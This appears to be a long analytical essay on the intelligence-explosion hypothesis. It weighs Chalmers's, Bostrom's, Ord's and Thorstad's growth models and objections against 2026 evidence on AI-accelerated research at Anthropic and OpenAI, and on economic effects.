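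The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers says that the method must be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

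For the third premise, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that skill at designing intelligent machines increases in proportion to intelligence. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the machines it can design are also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than those the other can design. This rules out gains that shrink with each generation. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th step brings intelligence to more than a hundred times its starting level, which Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence. The thesis has to hold only for that many generations, and only for some class of machines that people can build.

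Chalmers offers thin evidence that greater intelligence brings greater design ability. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can produce a large difference in what they design, such as that between a computer and nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support, and Chalmers's example is one of the main arguments he criticizes. Thorstad points out that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines had any design ability of their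 own to pass on.

Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it. He also reports a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. A defender of Good's inference has to explain why designing AI is different. The best explanation is probably that a designer can change the machine's "brain" as well as its education, but this shows only that the limit set by pupils' brains doesn't apply to AI.

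A common but weaker objection is that intelligence is not a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers replies that the argument works just as well for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would follow to the extent that they depend on it. It is unclear how many would, so a machine might become an extremely good programmer and remain mediocre at making peace.

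### Bostrom's effort and resistance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the loop in terms of effort and resistance. His word for effort is "optimization power", meaning the amount of design work that goes into a system, weighted by quality. His word for resistance is "recalcitrance", meaning the amount of such work that it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. It follows that

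rate of improvement = effort / resistance.

Once a machine does most of its own design work, the effort going into its design rises with its intelligence, I. If resistance, the work needed for each further unit of intelligence, stays constant, the machine improves at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. Faster growth requires resistance to fall as the machine improves. Bostrom supposes that it falls as 1/I, so that doubling the machine's intelligence halves the resistance. On that assumption, if the machine does all the design work, it improves at a rate proportional to I², and its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

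In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before 18 months, and is infinite at 18 months. One can reproduce these figures by assuming that people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, that they keep working at the same pace, and that the machine's own contribution equals theirs at the start. With time in months and I = 1 at the start, this gives

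dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I).

In the brackets, the 1 is human effort and the I is the machine's effort. The I outside the brackets comes from the falling resistance. Without that outer I, intelligence would only have tripled after 18 months.

Bostrom's evidence that resistance falls this way is Moore's law. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in a roughly constant effort, resistance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad objects that capacity is not intelligence and that the effort was far from constant. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

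The point about effort is correct, but it weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. With a doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so eighteen times the effort was adding three million times as many transistors a year. Each doubling became harder, but Bostrom defines resistance per additional unit, and that fell by a factor of about 165,000. Correcting for effort changes 1/I to roughly 1/I^0.8, and intelligence in the model still reaches infinity. The objection that transistors are not units of intelligence is much more serious, because without some such unit Bostrom has no historical evidence.

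Bostrom also gives specific reasons to expect low resistance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first brain simulations, feed an AI a whole library, or add more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap. This could happen, but the suggestion assumes much of what he is trying to show.

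### One equation for the loop

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use a more general form of the same idea:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how strongly A affects the speed of further improvement. Doubling A multiplies that speed by 2^r. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives the following results.

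| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | linear |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | quadratic |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years | exponential |
| 3/2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 years | infinite after 2 years |

When r is below 1, growth falls behind any exponential, and when r is negative it falls behind even a straight line. When r is above 1, even slightly, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. People tend to treat r = 1 as the border between safety and explosion because of this difference, but over a limited range crossing it changes little, and a loop with r below 1 can still produce large gains. Ten doublings, which multiply capability about a thousandfold, take 13.9 years if r is 0.9 and 7.5 years if r is 1.1.

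The main reason to expect a low r is that discoveries use up the easy problems. The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β is positive, because good ideas get harder to find. Because A has an exponent below 1, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones explained the exponential growth that actually occurred by exponential population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

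AI can supply researchers much faster than parents can. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computers, so that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, where C is the computing power available for it. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the loop equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate for a fixed human staff and an AI staff, but r is 0.6 for the human staff and 1.2 for the AI staff. If β were 0.8 instead, the AI staff's r would be only 0.8.

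So diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion, but this is an explosion in the quantity of research labour. Ord stresses that nothing in the model makes the ten-billionth AI researcher cleverer than the first. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would work better. It is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold, including that there is no ceiling and that AI can do every part of the research.

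### Generation time

The loop equation describes a smooth process, but AI research moves in steps. A model helps to design the next one, which can't help with anything until it has been trained. Ord calls the length of one turn of the loop the "generation time". A new way of making chips can take decades and a better training method takes months, while an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds.

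The steps matter because no finite number of finite improvements adds up to infinity. With r = 2 and A and k both starting at 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity after one year. If AI instead improves once a year by the amount the equation gives, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, in the fifth year, 3,263,442. This is double exponential growth and would change the world very quickly, but A is finite in every year.

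Ord's theorem states exactly when a loop with steps can produce a mathematical singularity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times taken by successive turns. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level if the turns continue.

If the durations of the turns have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many turns cannot take it past that bound. If the sum is finite and capability grows without bound, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time, and by the end of it capability has passed every finite level.

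A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, not just to shrink towards zero. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the generations become as short as anyone likes, but their total time is infinite, so no improvement per generation, however large, can produce a singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and adding just 1/n to capability in the nth generation is enough to produce one. The size of each improvement hardly matters, provided that the improvements do not shrink so fast that their sum is finite.

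Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published the oldest worked example in 1985. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years because human engineers work on them, and that AI systems of human ability, running on those computers, then take over the engineering. The first doubling takes two years. The AI engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that speed need not double with each generation. It is enough if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, although n times as fast would be too slow.

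Suppose next that every generation must take at least three months, however fast the engineers think, because making the chips takes time. Three months is an invented figure, and a very optimistic one.

| End of year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |
| 10 | – | about 537 million |

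The two versions are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the version with a minimum settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth. This is very fast, but it is still exponential growth and never becomes infinite. The rate depends heavily on the minimum. A six-month minimum would allow fourfold growth a year, and a one-month minimum would allow 4,096-fold growth.

Ord thinks that any real loop will have a minimum of this kind. He finds it plausible that AI would move from exponential growth at human speed, through a period of rising growth rates, to a faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off. He also warns that rising growth rates could not confirm that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, the figures would fit a curve that stays finite for ever, although many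 people would see one heading for infinity.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

Thorstad begins with the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is one that is improbable before anybody looks at the evidence. The rule applies to the conclusion of the argument, not to each premise. Thorstad takes the conclusion to be sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and he is right that this needs a great deal of support. The best reply is to make a weaker claim, such as that AI research might go several times faster for a few years, which is much less extraordinary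 and needs less evidence. Very steep growth is also not unusual in computing, where the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad's objection only shifts the burden of proof. Chalmers argues that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, so the subject would still be important even if Thorstad is right about the burden of proof.

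Next, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. This is an objection to the proportionality thesis, or, in the loop equation, a reason to expect a low r. Replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, he says, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. He adds that small losses of productivity compound into a large one over many turns of the loop.

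Jones's model already includes this effect, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis build it into their models. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers, which also compounds, grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example from computing tends to support the hypothesis. The research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold over 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, their number would grow faster than the difficulty. In Jones's terms, β is about a fifth of λ on these figures, and growth stops accelerating only when β is as large as λ.

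This calculation is too favorable to the loop, since it assumes that chip-making needs only researchers, and drug research has plainly fared much worse. Difficulty may also jump once a method is nearly exhausted, bringing progress to a halt. Ord notes that the standard model rules out such a halt only because of the equation it uses. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, progress would neither rise to infinity nor keep accelerating. A large number of new AI researchers would still bring a burst of progress, but it would fade. How fast ideas are getting harder to find in AI research itself has to be measured.

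The bottleneck objection is the most damaging. Thorstad borrows an example about algorithms from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. AI research also includes slow steps, such as building chip factories, generating electricity and waiting for experiments to finish. The objection therefore counts against the assumption, implicit in L = CA, that AI labour can replace everything else. It also counts against Chalmers's "soon" and gives a reason to expect a minimum generation time.

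If any step in research cannot be sped up, the speed of research cannot rise without limit. How much it can rise depends on that step's share of the work. If the step makes up half the work, research can at most double its speed, which few people would call an explosion. If it makes up a hundredth, research can become up to a hundred times as fast. Probably the best reply is Ord's, that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous because it would pack ten years of progress at the human pace into each year, whatever the shape of the curve. Defenders of the argument can also say that improving software requires no new factories, although it does require experiments on existing computers, which take time.

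Bottlenecks can also combine with ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose that bottlenecks limit AI research to ten times its old speed and that each doubling of capability takes 14 per cent more research than the last. If a doubling used to take two years, the first one now takes about ten weeks, and the eighteenth takes about two years again. The first seventeen doublings take roughly twelve years, compared with 34 at the old pace, and multiply capability by about 130,000. The 14 per cent figure is based on the chip industry's record and the tenfold limit is invented, but the example shows how both objections can be sound and still leave room for a large, temporary acceleration.

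Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical limits eventually stop every process of this kind. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates dangerous heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. This challenges the assumption that machines can keep designing better machines. It rules out an infinite rise in computing power, and hardly anyone on the other side disagrees. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence, so the limits probably leave plenty of room above human intelligence.

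That reply works for the ultimate limits but not for nearer ones. Ord lists several limits that a loop could reach first, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and a lack of training data on subjects that people seldom write about. An explosion that hit one of these could end not far above human level. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows at what point such frictions will start to slow progress, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite improvement, but they rule out a large acceleration only if one of them is close.

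Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Almost nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements. If this pattern holds, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

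Ord answers that the pattern depends partly on the scale. Researchers measure strength at chess and Go with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one against the weaker player, and 800 points means a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly and its odds of winning grow exponentially. Neither description is more correct. This accounts for the chess and Go results, but it doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts, where accuracy is itself what people want. It also does little to help Chalmers, who admits that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails.

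This objection does not rule out an infinite rise, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Nor does it rule out a large acceleration in research, which people can measure in years saved, without intelligence scores. But it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who forecasts machines "a thousand times more intelligent" than people. They need to explain what the thousand measures and why a machine with that score could do the remarkable things they predict.

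Chalmers also replies that even if machines were never much cleverer than the best human thinkers, there could be a great many of them and they could run very fast. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In practice, such a being would be far more capable than any person, whatever it scored on an intelligence test. But the Manhattan Project also had to build huge plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, and quicker thinking would have shortened that work much less.

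## What the evidence to 2026 shows

If machines had started to design better machines fast enough to leave people behind, AI systems would be improving at an accelerating rate. Acceleration alone would not prove that this had happened, because companies can also speed up progress by hiring more people and buying more chips. A self-improvement loop has to speed up AI research even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. For human life to change drastically within a few years, the wider economy must also start growing faster.

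Each of these could happen without the next. By the end of 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI capabilities had accelerated. The evidence that AI itself was the main cause at one company was incomplete and mostly confidential. Nobody had shown that the loop could sustain itself, and the wider economy had hardly responded.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a model a large set of tasks and compares its results with the time people need for the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The 80 per cent horizon is stricter and therefore shorter. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that the best 80 per cent horizon rose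 from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic.

By May 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses a new set with much longer tasks. According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR relied on estimates of how long people would take for the longest tasks, so its measurements are less certain at the top of the scale.

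The new set also includes tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in the same way, and a machine that designs its own successor would have to make that choice well.

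The horizon's growth rate has risen at least once, shortening its doubling time. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but three to four months from 2024 onward. The research group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Since September 2024, that score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year.

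A steady climb on this index already means exponential improvement by METR's measure. Naam's rule of thumb is that five more points double the 80 per cent horizon, so 14 points a year would double it about every four months. Only a steeper line would count as further acceleration, and the best publicly released models had not produced one up to September 2026.

Much of this progress depends on inputs that people pay for. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) into three factors. Each year hardware becomes about 1.5 times as cost-effective, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold. If spending stopped growing, the yearly factor would fall to 4.5. AI might improve the hardware and the algorithms, but it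 can raise spending only if customers and investors provide more money.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

The most careful public attempt to measure the loop is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the loop equation. Their answer depends on three quantities:

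- How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and the chips used for experiments have also roughly tripled. So 1 per cent more effort brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.
- How much capability rises when algorithms improve. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 ECI points. The calculation assumes that an algorithm twice as efficient is worth the same as twice the computing power.
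- How much research effort rises when capability improves by one point. Almost no direct evidence exists on this.

They therefore solve for the last quantity. Suppose that one more point of capability lets AI add 15 per cent to research effort. Algorithms then become about 15 per cent more efficient, which is worth roughly one more point. Each gain thus leads to another of about the same size, and above 15 per cent each leads to a larger one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

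Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

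At 9 per cent, one extra point of capability leads to about 0.6 of a point more, then about 0.35, with further shrinking gains bringing the total towards 2.4 points. This loop makes every outside improvement more valuable, but it would slow down if the outside improvements stopped.

This estimate is very rough. The fourfold figure is people's guess about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If the gain were twofold, the estimate would fall to 4 per cent per point. The figure also covers only human work, which is one part of research effort. If human work made up a third of the total and computing power the rest, a fourfold gain in labour would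 raise total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. The engineers were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8.

These problems suggest that 9 per cent is too high, or at least unreliable. But it is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table recalculates the threshold for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, keeping their other assumptions.

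| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (large models, initial training only) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13–14% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a newer estimate) | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. These numbers best support the conclusion that the loop falls short, but an error of a factor of two would reverse it.

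Even a loop above the threshold might soon weaken. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, the others become a bottleneck and the acceleration is temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

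Some algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. In that version, once algorithms are good enough for the available computers, improving them further doesn't raise capability until someone builds larger ones. Researchers have found that recent algorithmic progress favoured large models. This may be because developers were designing for ever larger computers, in which case they might have found different improvements if their computers had stopped growing.

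### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads". It stood at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without getting results any sooner. Code counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

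The speed of progress is more informative. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached this line, and it let METR check.

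METR's 11-week investigation drew on unreleased models' test scores, data on training and staffing, and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, so that without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

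METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can check little of it. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help rival developers. The published figures also depend on the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models.

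Naam suggests that Anthropic started behind its competitors and caught up, which fits the figure of 1.4 because catching up would make Anthropic's own line steeper without an equal change at the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute, so extra money for experiments, data or staff could still have contributed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow and that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers.

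Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

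A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing while METR was measuring. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop at half the critical strength eventually doubles the pace of progress and then holds it there, if outside inputs keep growing as before. A loop of that strength would require each ECI point to add about 8 per cent to research effort, which is close to their estimate of 9 per cent and so compatible with METR's finding. The danger is that the effect rises steeply near the critical strength. The pace would be four times the old one at three-quarters of the critical strength, and ten times at nine-tenths.

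METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this and the doubled pace that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But METR said that it was not confident in its conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but has changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. A twofold speed-up from extra AI labour refutes people who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent it, but leaves open whether the same shortage would prevent a fivefold or tenfold one.

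### Sixteen minutes of real work

Naam thinks benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do inside a company. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own researchers gave to AI agents. By his calculation, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the ECI gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

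He is right that METR's horizons don't show how long a job one can safely leave to an agent. He acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

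Requiring 80 per cent success greatly shortens the estimated time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI's data can give a horizon of sixteen minutes at the 80 per cent standard or a couple of hours at a lower one.

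For a self-improvement loop, reliability is probably the better guide, because someone has to notice and repair the failures, and if only people can do this, they remain the bottleneck. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. This is about what one would expect if AI were greatly speeding up some parts of research while leaving others to human researchers.

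### Sixty years without validation

The information-systems scholar Mohamed El Louadi, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), described the intelligence explosion as a hypothesis that had gone sixty years "without empirical validation". He argued that no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He added that people had conceived every major advance in AI design and that companies were paying more and more for each improvement.

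Much of this was a fair description, and the central claim is still true. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own. No known system designs its successors without people. If a hypothesis predicts so much, evidence for it should eventually appear.

Good predicted what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and after sixty years nobody had built one. That counts against his timetable, but it is little evidence of what such a machine would do.

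Two of El Louadi's graphs are also weaker evidence than he supposes. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden upward turn. He calculated that line from the growth of computing power, using a formula that converts computing power into performance, rather than from test results. It would have been smooth even if AI had been improving itself rapidly. In the other graph, yearly gains on a test called MMLU shrink from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending on AI rises almost fivefold. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

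Evidence since then changes one important part of his argument, the claim that nobody had observed recursive self-improvement. People have now observed it in the broad sense of AI helping to build better AI, and METR thinks the effect at Anthropic is large. But nobody has observed a loop that needs no growing supply of people, money and chips. El Louadi's point about rising costs applies to that loop, and METR's report does not answer it.

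### The wider economy

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* notes that if Kurzweil's argument is right, income growth should speed up as the singularity approaches. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in American statistics. If computers were on the way to taking over production, productivity growth should be rising, along with capital owners' share of national income and information technology's share of capital. Some indicators had moved in the predicted direction, but most had not, and he concluded that an economic singularity was not near. His data are good evidence that decades of cheaper computing had not set off explosive growth, but they end before the present generation of AI and are weaker evidence about machines that can do research.

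Evidence from businesses supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. Firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology, and executives may not notice small effects, but they would probably notice a transformation already under way across the economy.

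Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This apparent acceleration could have happened without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

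The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, explained why very rapid progress in computing might do so little for the economy. His explanation rests on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when it gets cheaper. If a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing makes people buy more than 1 per cent more of it, computing takes a growing share of spending, but if they buy less than 1 per cent more, its share shrinks as it improves.

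If computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and becomes 40 per cent more productive each year, it adds about two percentage points to yearly growth. If demand is weak and its share falls to 1 per cent, it adds only 0.4 points, even though the technology is improving just as fast. If its share rises to 50 per cent, it adds 20 points. Quiggin took the possibility of a rising share seriously. He wrote that productivity growth in communications had been 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 per cent around 1990 for anything that people could send digitally. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant, whether or not Kurzweil's singularity followed.

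Quiggin republished *The Singularity has been postponed* in October 2026 because he thought it already contained the analysis that economists were now applying to AI (Quiggin, 2026). The essay contrasts rapid progress in computing with slow change elsewhere. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship a century earlier, and Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation before. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy has to explain how it will speed up activities like these, or why people will stop needing them.

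Research outside AI has also become less productive. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose count of chip researchers Thorstad used against Bostrom, found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need more and more research to keep progress steady. Steady growth has therefore depended on adding researchers, and the supply of people is limited.

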